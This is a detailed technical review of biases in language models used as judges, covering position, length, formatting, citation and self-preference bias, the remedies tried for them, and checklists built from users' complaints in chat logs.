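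Flip rates are a safer basis for comparing judges than the net-bias column. If a judge always names a winner, its net bias can't exceed half its flip rate, which for Qwen would be about 0.095. Qwen's reported net bias is 0.192, twice that, and 9 of the 17 judges with both measurements exceed this limit. Ties may be the reason. A perfectly consistent judge that called 10% of pairs a tie would choose the first slot in 45% of its verdicts, and this formula would give it a bias of 0.05 even though position had no effect. Qwen's flip rate is enough to show that its verdicts depend on the order.

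Newer judges aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly reacts to order, but GPT-5.4 had a larger reported net bias than GPT-4o, at least with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Small, cheap models are still the most affected. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

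### Remedies and their costs

In the earlier example, suppose the 70 consistent verdicts favour Model A 42 times and Model B 28 times. If A's answers always come first, A also wins the 24 pairs where the judge picks whichever answer comes first, for a win rate of 66%. If A's answers always come second, A gains only the 6 pairs where the judge picks whichever comes second, and its win rate is 48%. The order alone therefore decides which model is ahead.

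Averaging the results from both orders gives A a win rate of 57%. Each model has the favoured slot once per pair, so the advantage cancels out. This requires twice as many calls to the judge.

**Counting flips as ties** is the method Zheng and colleagues used. It costs the same and also gives 57% if a tie is worth half a win. If the researcher leaves ties out, the figure becomes 60% and is based on 70 pairs instead of 100. Such a tie means only that the judge couldn't rank the answers reliably, and one may still be better than the other.

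**Randomising the order** needs only one call per pair. It gives 57% on average, but the result of any single test will vary around that figure because a coin toss decides each of the 30 order-dependent pairs. The standard error from the coin tosses alone is about 2.7 percentage points with 100 pairs, and about 1 point with 805 pairs, the size of AlpacaEval. Randomising therefore works well for ranking models on a large test, but it doesn't make the verdict on any particular pair more reliable.

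None of these methods recovers the correct verdict on the 30 flipped pairs. Averaging credits each model with 15 of them, regardless of which answers are better. Even if all 70 consistent verdicts are correct, A's true share of wins could be anything from 42% to 72%. When two models are closely matched, most pairs may flip. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT, averaged over both orders, was a plausible-looking 42.5%, but the verdict was the same in both orders on only 14 of the 80 questions.

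Wang and colleagues also checked whether balancing brought verdicts closer to human ones. Three of the researchers judged the 80 comparisons, and their majority view served as the standard. GPT-4 matched it 52.7% of the time when it gave scores before its explanation and 56.5% when it explained first, both for $2.00. Averaging six sets of scores in one order raised this to 60.9%, and averaging three sets in each order raised it to 62.5%, both for $6.38. At equal cost, balancing gained about one question in 80, which is too small to mean much, though the gain was somewhat larger with ChatGPT as the judge (55.6% to 58.7%). The best result came from sending the least stable fifth of the questions to people, which raised agreement to 73.8% for $23.10. The individual annotators averaged 71.7%, at $30 each.

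In a much larger test, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) scored 50 openly available judges on eight benchmarks with human labels. Averaging over the two orders raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% and improved it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 45.6%. The judges also favoured longer answers, which were usually wrong in that set. Position bias had partly hidden this error, so balancing the order made it more visible.

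Some researchers try to make the judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made calls four times as expensive and left agreement with people about the same. Another option is to allow or encourage ties. Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "Equal" option to their basic prompt increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, since judges often said "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. They also had the judges assess separate qualities, such as coherence, one at a time, which raised disagreement in seven of the eight settings. With this method, adding both the "Equal" option and a written analysis before the judgment cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with using neither, though part of this gain only offset the earlier increase. Even with both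 additions, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties.

A judge that can call ties may also miss the better answer. With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5 32B never chose between Usami and colleagues' equivalent answers. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge picked it 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it called many of these pairs ties too.

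Balancing the order takes more calls when there are more than two answers. Shi and colleagues used three calls to rotate three answers through every position. GPT-4o chose the same winner every time for 68% of these sets, compared with 76% of pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 34% of the sets, compared with 70% of pairs. Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects but has other problems.

### Where the bias arises in the model

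Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but they didn't test either idea. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the parts responsible in 41 open judges. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and switched off the few that seemed to contribute most to the bias. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads identified on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%, so the same heads seem to contribute to it across different material.

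A good part of the bias still remained, and the experiment doesn't explain why training produces such heads. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside researchers don't have for GPT-4 or Claude, so they still have to swap the order of the answers when using those models as judges.

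## Separating quality from length, polish and the judge's own style

Length bias and self-preference are harder to test for than position bias, because length and authorship can correlate with quality. A longer answer often covers something that a shorter one leaves out, and a strong model's own answers may be better than those of the other models it judges. A judge that picks the longer answer on 60% of pairs, or its own answer on 60%, may be biased or may be right.

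To find out which, researchers have to hold quality fixed or measure it independently. They have tried four approaches:

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one answer but keep its substance | Pad it, or add a fake citation | The edit may make the answer better or worse |
| Adjust the verdicts statistically | Estimate the win rate at equal length | Quality may rise and fall with length |
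| Give the same answers to different judges | Compare how a model's relative and other judges rate it | Judges may differ without anyone knowing which is right |
| Use an outside standard | Human votes, or a known correct answer | People share some biases, and many requests have no correct answer |

### Padding an answer

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it called the padded answer better than the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

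With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test is also fairly easy for a strong judge, because a list that repeats itself is plainly worse. It is harder to say whether a reader gains anything from the background, caveats and pleasantries that make up ordinary padding. A judge could pass this test and still favour answers padded in that way.

### Adjusting a win rate for length

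Dubois and colleagues showed how much the length of answers could change AlpacaEval scores. They told models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against its normal answers, while its verbose answers won 64.3%.

Longer answers may deserve some of their advantage, since detail can be useful. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data they examined. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model developers could raise a model's rank by making its answers longer, and Dubois and colleagues doubted that people would have rewarded the added length to the same extent.

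Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length. It uses a logistic regression, which turns a sum of influences into a probability. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Here logistic(t) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the three terms stand for the model, the length and the instruction:

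- θₘ − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long adds little.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows the two models to cope with it differently.

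Dubois and colleagues first estimate each instruction's difficulty from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change existing scores. To get the adjusted win rate, they set ΔL to zero, which removes the length term, and average over the 805 instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

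Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the total is 0.36 and the model has a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. According to the regression, the judge prefers this model's answer because of its length.

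The adjustment made scores much less sensitive to the instruction about detail. These are win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
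| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

For Mixtral the effect almost disappears, but Claude 2.1 still gains 12 points by being verbose. That could be leftover bias, or its concise answers may have omitted something useful.

The leaderboard also matched human votes more closely. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places.

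The correction assumes that φ measures only the effect of length. The regression estimates φ from how a model's results vary with the length of its answers. If a model gives longer answers on the subjects it handles best, those answers will win partly because they are good. φ will then include some of the effect of quality, and removing the length term will also remove some of the credit the model should get for better answers.

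Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer might exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed those losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on the length coefficient φ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

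The method also assumes that models should be compared as if their answers were equally long, although the answers users receive differ in length. If a model writes more because it answers all three parts of a question, the adjustment may remove part of its advantage.

*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of real users' requests by Lin and colleagues, has a simpler rule. Its judge can call one answer much better or slightly better than another. If the slightly better answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, the win becomes a tie. In the cover-letter example, the 420-word letter would lose a slight win over the 170-word letter but keep a large one. The rule works on a single pair and needs no regression. But it will sometimes turn a long answer's deserved win into a tie, and it never gives a win to a short answer that the judge wrongly marked down.

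### Do newer judges still favour length?

Norman and colleagues report that length bias is now a minor problem. For each of their 21 judges, they correlated the verdict on two MT-Bench answers with the difference in the answers' length. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They used a single prompt, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or restricted for several models, and they caution against applying the result to other setups.

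Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested edited answers instead and found large differences between judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, with instructions to add no new facts. A judge's score is the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer version minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. Norman and colleagues had tested all five of Soumik's judges:

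| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs and few ties, the standard error of the scores in the last column is about 0.14. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude could therefore be due to chance, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are unlikely to be. All five judges could recognise an answer that was longer for a good reason. When Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the full version at least 88% of the time.

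Reasoning settings don't explain why the two studies' findings differ. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o had no built-in reasoning for Norman and colleagues to switch off, yet Llama has one of the lowest correlations in the table and the strongest preference for padding.

The correlations would be surprising even for judges with no length bias. MT-Bench's chatbots differ widely in quality, and people often prefer longer answers, so a judge that agrees with people on five out of six untied comparisons should also tend to pick the longer answer. If it did so 60% of the time, and length counted simply as "longer" or "shorter", the correlation would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.01 would mean that the longer answer won only 50.5% of the time. It is hard to believe that length, and everything that goes with it, had so little effect on the choices of all 21 judges, which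 came from nine providers.

A slip in the calculation could produce exactly this pattern. Norman and colleagues measured bias by showing each pair in both orders. Take the letters of 420 and 170 words, and a judge that always prefers the longer one:

| Order | Verdict | Length of A minus length of B | Same figure if nobody updates it after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long letter is A | A | +250 | +250 |
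| Long letter is B | B | −250 | +250 |

In the third column, the verdict favours the longer answer both times. In the last column, the same length difference is paired once with a win for A and once with a win for B, so the two verdicts cancel out. Every consistent pair of verdicts would cancel like this, so the correlation would be close to zero however much the judge favoured long answers.

Norman and colleagues don't say whether they changed the sign after the swap, so this is only a possible explanation. They credit their measure to Dubois and colleagues, but that paper used the regression described above, not a simple correlation. Until someone recalculates the figures from the individual judgments, they are weak evidence that length bias has gone away. Soumik had to correct a similar mistake in an earlier analysis, which scored the judges by which slot they chose even though the expanded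 answer was in the first slot in 34 of the 50 pairs and the second in the other 16.

The newest judges may have the opposite tendency. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran tests from CALM, a collection that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built in *Justice or Prejudice?* to measure twelve biases. The padding test uses 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each has two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and GPT-4 Turbo lengthens one of the two. Ye and colleagues padded only the less clear answer, while Lukassen and colleagues also tried padding the clearer one.

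They measured the share of verdicts that changed when an answer was padded, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the original prompt again. They called a judge biased if the difference was clearly above 5 percentage points. By this standard, all five of their 2026 judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) were biased when the better answer was padded. These judges marked padded answers down, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded them. Every judge had been instructed to ignore length.

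The original version of the test padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding would have looked perfectly robust. It isn't clear whether penalizing padding is a fault, because padding can spoil a good answer, and Lukassen and colleagues didn't ask people whether the padded answer was still the better one.

A correction designed for judges that favor long answers could do harm here. WildBench's rule would take slight wins away from long answers even if the judge had already marked them down for their length. The regression can correct for a bias toward long or short answers, because φ can be positive or negative.

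### Self-preference and family preference

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing the win rates that judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself at all. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether models favour themselves. They added that a controlled test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

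Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a way to detect differences in judges' standards without human labels. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from two datasets, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time and the two figures would add up to 100%. The sum was above 100% for every pair of models, so for each pair there must have been some articles on which both models preferred their own summary.

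They also asked each model which summaries it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when choosing between its own summary and one it hadn't written. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on this task with 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that it isn't proof. Both scores measure how confident a model is in its choices, so training that only made it more confident could have raised both. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same linear relationship between the scores.

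An experiment with false labels gives more direct evidence. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to prefer whichever summary the prompt described as their own, even when the description was wrong. The other dataset showed no clear effect. Researchers can avoid this effect by leaving out the labels, but a model may still prefer its own style.

Panickssery and colleagues had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so they couldn't tell how much of the preference was undeserved. They also mention a test on short fables in which GPT-4 recognised its own text less than half the time, so its success with news summaries may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

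Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with quality by giving the same answers to several judges. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts:

194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures preference for a judge's own model family rather than strict self-preference. A family's support is its share of wins, and each family gets half a win if the judge contradicts itself when the order of the answers changes. The third column below is calculated from the published figures, since each judge's support must average 50% across the four families.

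| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's average support for the other families | Other judges' average support for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Measuring a judge's bias by comparing its support for its own model family with its support for the others mixes favouritism with quality. By this measure, Qwen's judge has a bias of 16 points and Yi's has none, but the judges as a group also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest.

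Awuni and colleagues separate the two by writing the support that judge j gives to family c as

P(j, c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γⱼ_c

where μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the judge's general tendency, b_c is the family's general strength and γⱼ_c is what is left over for that particular combination. Comparing families under one judge gives 4/3 × (b + γ) for the judge's own family, which still includes the family's strength. Comparing different judges of the same family gives 4/3 × γ, because b is the same for all of them. The factor of 4/3 appears because the values for the four families, or four judges, add up to zero, so the other three average −1/3 of the one in question.

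By this second measure, every family gets extra support from its own judge: 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. The average is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Yi's judge had looked neutral only because Yi's answers were weak.

That is enough to affect a close ranking. In a May 2026 snapshot of AlpacaEval's ten best models, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours were smaller than 6.7 points, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. The estimate may also be too low, because the judges picked different winners in the two orders on 55.4% of pairs, and splitting those wins equally hides any family preference in them.

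The result shows that the judge's family matters, but not which judge is right. A Gemma judge might be rewarding a real strength of Gemma models. To check this, Awuni and colleagues took 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed and added the human verdict to their statistical model. The same-family effect barely changed (0.370 without the verdict, 0.382 with it). This suggests that quality doesn't explain the effect, though the annotators' overall agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.48).

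Familiarity may explain part of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Judges found these answers easier to predict, giving each word or word fragment about twice the probability, on average, that they gave to text from other families. When the researchers took this into account, the same-family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, and something else could make a text both predictable and appealing to the same judge. But even without recognising the author, a judge could favour text that resembles what it would have written.

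These are all open models from 2024, and the study included no GPT or Claude judge. Dubois and colleagues ran a small comparison that included both, in which GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judged the same models. Mistral gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude gave it 28.2%. Mistral's figure is about 15 points above the average of the other two, but it also gave every other model a higher win rate than they did, by about 6 to 11 points on average, so its self-preference looks more like 4 to 9 points. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, with Mistral below GPT-4 Turbo and Claude.

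### Fake citations, confident tone and formatting

CALM's authority test checks whether a judge is more likely to choose an answer because it cites a source. Ye and colleagues had a model invent a plausible reference and attach it to the worse answer. An unbiased judge should still choose the better answer.

Lukassen and colleagues tested the citation on both the better and the worse answer, and found the opposite effect. Most of their judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The median accuracy of these models was 66% without a citation, 81% with a fake citation on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer. The models tended to mark down whichever answer had the citation, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that they judged quality better. Citations on the better answer also swayed the 2026 language-model judges.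 Marking down these answers may be reasonable, since the references were invented and some were implausible. Only a test with real references could show whether judges also mark down honest sourcing.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found the opposite problem. They took questions with known answers and had a model add fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about what guessing would give. These figures cover only the altered pairs, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the additions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, so the false answers may already have sounded plausible.

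Confident tone and formatting misled the same three judges less often. Their accuracy was between 92.4% and 99.0% when wrong answers were assertive and correct ones hedged. It was between 91.2% and 97.6% when wrong answers had equations, headings and labelled steps and correct ones were plain text.

Formatting matters much more when neither answer is wrong. Soumik showed judges the same content with and without markdown (the headings, bullets and bold type that chatbots often use). The preference for markdown, scored the same way as in the length test, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. These figures average over both orders of the two versions, so order can't explain them.

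Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are too few to show what readers in general prefer, but most of the judges chose markdown much more often than these two did. A benchmark that compares two good models is closer to Soumik's test than to a test with right and wrong answers, so formatting could decide many of its verdicts.

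Emotional tone can affect judgments even of answers to factual questions. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was rewritten this way, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the language-model judges of 2026 also showed a bias. But the better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and the rewrite may have made it less clear.

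### What a warning achieves

A cheap remedy is to tell the judge about the bias. Yin and colleagues added a description of one bias at a time to the prompt and measured accuracy on 500 altered pairs for each. These are the results without and with the warning:

| Feature of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
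| Confident tone | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Greater length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Polished formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

The warning helped a lot against fake citations, by 12 to 24 points, but hardly at all against length or formatting. Gemma didn't improve on length even though it had plenty of room to do so.

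For length, having each judge check its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again worked better than the warning. When Yin and colleagues tried this, Gemma's accuracy on the length test rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, and Opus's from 94.0% to 98.6%. On fake citations, however, the warning helped Opus more, correcting 62 of the 106 questions it had originally got wrong, compared with 28 for the second check. During that check, Opus often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, yet still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

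The second look also worked better when the researchers named the bias. With a general instruction to look for "any systematic bias", Opus's accuracy on the length test rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. Giving it definitions of all seven biases in the study raised its accuracy to 97.8%, so a researcher doesn't need to know in advance which bias is present, as long as the list includes it.

These gains may have a drawback that the experiment couldn't detect. The fake citations were always on the wrong answer, so a judge that penalized every citation would have improved its score as much as one that learned to check the claims. The typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' study also penalized citations, which lowered their accuracy by 25 points when the better answer had the citation. A fair test of a warning would put the citation on the correct answer half the time.

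Prompts can also reduce a bias without mentioning it. Soumik found that asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, so most of it remained. None of Soumik's strategies reduced length bias in every judge.

Warning a judge to ignore length could be wrong for a particular request, even if the warning worked perfectly. An applicant whose form allows 200 words needs a judge that rejects a 420-word letter for its length.

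## Checklists drawn from users' complaints in chat logs

A checklist derived from users is meant to make a judge score answers by what users want instead of by its own preferences. When a chatbot's first answer misses the point, many users say what is wrong with it without being asked and try again, so chat logs already contain many complaints that show what users want.

### What the argument predicts

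A small formula makes the argument easier to test. For two answers to one request:

lead of A = w × U + (1 − w) × T ± p

- U is how much better A meets wishes that the request left out.
- T is how much the judge's default taste favours A.
- w is the weight the judge gives to the user's wishes, from 0 (it doesn't know them) to 1.
- p is the advantage of the favoured slot, added if A is in it and subtracted if B is.

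Letter A wins if its lead over letter B is above zero. Suppose the judge's own preference favours A (420 words) by 2 points on an arbitrary scale, the user's wishes favour B (170 words) by 3, and p is 0.5.

| Case | w | Lead of A before position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 0 | 2.0 | A in both orders |
| Checklist with some weight | 0.4 | 0.0 | Depends on the order |
| Checklist with heavy weight | 0.8 | −2.0 | B in both orders |
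| Heavy weight, but both letters meet every item (U = 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | Depends on the order |

The first prediction is that the judge's default taste matters less as w rises. Any self-preference that works through taste should also matter less, unless the judge model wrote the checklist and its taste got into the items.

A checklist does not change position bias, p, because it gives the judge no reason to treat the two slots more equally. But it can change how often p decides the result. Fewer verdicts will flip when the order changes if the checklist clearly separates two answers that the judge would otherwise have found close. More will flip if it cancels out the judge's taste, as in the second row, or if both answers pass every item.

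A user's checklist can move the judge towards shorter or longer answers, depending on what the user wants. A job applicant who complained that the first draft of a letter left out half the CV moves the judge towards the longer letter, while one who wants brevity has the opposite effect. In the first case, counting only how often the longer answer wins would make the judge look more biased towards verbosity, even though it was correctly following the applicant's request. The two effects could cancel when averaged over many users, so a fair test has to separate the requests by what the user wanted.

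### Judging without the complaint

Two studies compared answers written with and without access to a user's complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took requests from real chats in which the user had been dissatisfied. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the request alone and another from the request and the complaint. A reward model, trained to score answers as human raters would, then compared the two. The answer that took account of the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint.

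Showing the judge the complaint didn't raise the score of every new answer. Against the chatbot's original reply, the win rate of the answer written to address the complaint rose from 61% to 89%, while that of the answer written from scratch fell from 86% to 81%. But a 48% win rate is still only about even. Liu and colleagues concluded that complaints are a noisy guide to writing better answers.

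Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the grading instead. They took 500 difficult requests with answers by OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error into each answer, in four ways. One error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. A model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with a simulated user's message explaining the fix and once without. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real complaints.

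Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions in random order without seeing the complaint. The figures below cover only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other didn't, so the judge should always have preferred the one that fixed it.

| Model that revised the answer | Correct verdicts, planted errors | Correct verdicts, real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% of 205 | 34% of 215 |
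| Qwen3 8B | 80.9% of 574 | 54% of 274 |

Ties count as mistakes here, so a score of 34% means the judge didn't necessarily pick the worse revision in the other 66% of cases. The results for real complaints are also less reliable, because a judge model decided which revisions had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with a human check for planted errors (kappa = 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (kappa = 0.24). Even so, the result for planted errors shows that a strong 2026 judge can miss a repair that the user asked for.

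Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as when a person asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of complaints passed this filter. The filter makes sense for training a general chatbot, but it removes the wishes that a judge is least likely to guess, probably including the 200-word limit on the cover letter.

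### Learning the signs of satisfaction

To use complaints from a log, someone first has to find them. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed a method called SPUR, which learns the signs of satisfaction from conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. It has three stages:

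1. GPT-4 reads each marked conversation and gives up to three reasons, taken from what the user wrote, for the satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present. If it is, GPT-4 scores its likely effect on the user from 1 to 10, and otherwise the score is 0.

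The overall score is the sum for the satisfaction items minus the sum for the dissatisfaction items. If the applicant thanks the chatbot (4 points) but asks for a rewrite (8) and objects to the style (6), the score is 4 − (8 + 6) = −10.

These rubrics describe the user's behaviour, not the quality of an answer. "The user thanks the agent" helps to find satisfied users, but a judge can't use it to compare two cover letters.

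With about 400 marked conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, SPUR predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the method finds.) A simple regression on numerical representations of the text scored 73.3, GPT-4 without the rubrics scored 68.3, and a reward model scored 52.7. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model did worst because such models learn from other people's ratings, not from those of the person in the conversation. This is also the reason for wanting checklists derived from users.

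The signs don't transfer perfectly from one system to another. On three sets of conversations about bookings, services and film recommendations, rubrics learned from the same data raised F1 by 9% to 21% over the Copilot rubrics. SPUR also divides users into satisfied and dissatisfied, with no neutral category. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which used SPUR as a baseline, had to add a neutral band around zero.

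### From a complaint to a checklist

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turned such complaints into checklists for a judge. They used WildChat, which contains 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. Its users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. The figures here come from the revised *WildFeedback* (2026). Unless otherwise noted, "GPT-4" in their study means GPT-4o from May 2024.

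Suppose the applicant received the 420-word letter, then replied that the form allows only 200 words and asked the chatbot to leave out the gushing about the charity's mission. The method would handle this conversation as follows.

To find complaints, GPT-4o checks every user message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, slightly adapted from SPUR. The signs of satisfaction include gratitude, praise and following the chatbot's advice. The signs of dissatisfaction include asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error, wanting more detail and objecting to the style. GPT-4o should label the applicant's message "revision" and "style". Of the 148,715 conversations, GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447.

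**Summarising the preferences.** GPT-4o identifies the user's first attempt at the request and uses the feedback to write out the user's preferences as full sentences. Here the list might be "The user prefers a letter of under 200 words" and "The user prefers a letter without effusive praise". These sentences later become the checklist.

GPT-4o answers the request again with the preferences in its instructions. This new letter becomes the "preferred" answer, and the 420-word letter that caused the complaint becomes the "dispreferred" one. In a second version of the data, three small open models (Phi 3, Qwen 2 and Llama 3) each write both answers, one with the preferences and one without. Shi and colleagues collected 20,281 pairs with answers by GPT-4o, and between about 9,000 and 11,500 for each small model.

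GPT-4o receives the two letters, the checklist and the conversation up to the request. It analyses both letters, then chooses one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is slightly better, they are equal, B is slightly better, or B is much better. The prompt is borrowed from WildBench and includes an instruction to call ties sparingly.

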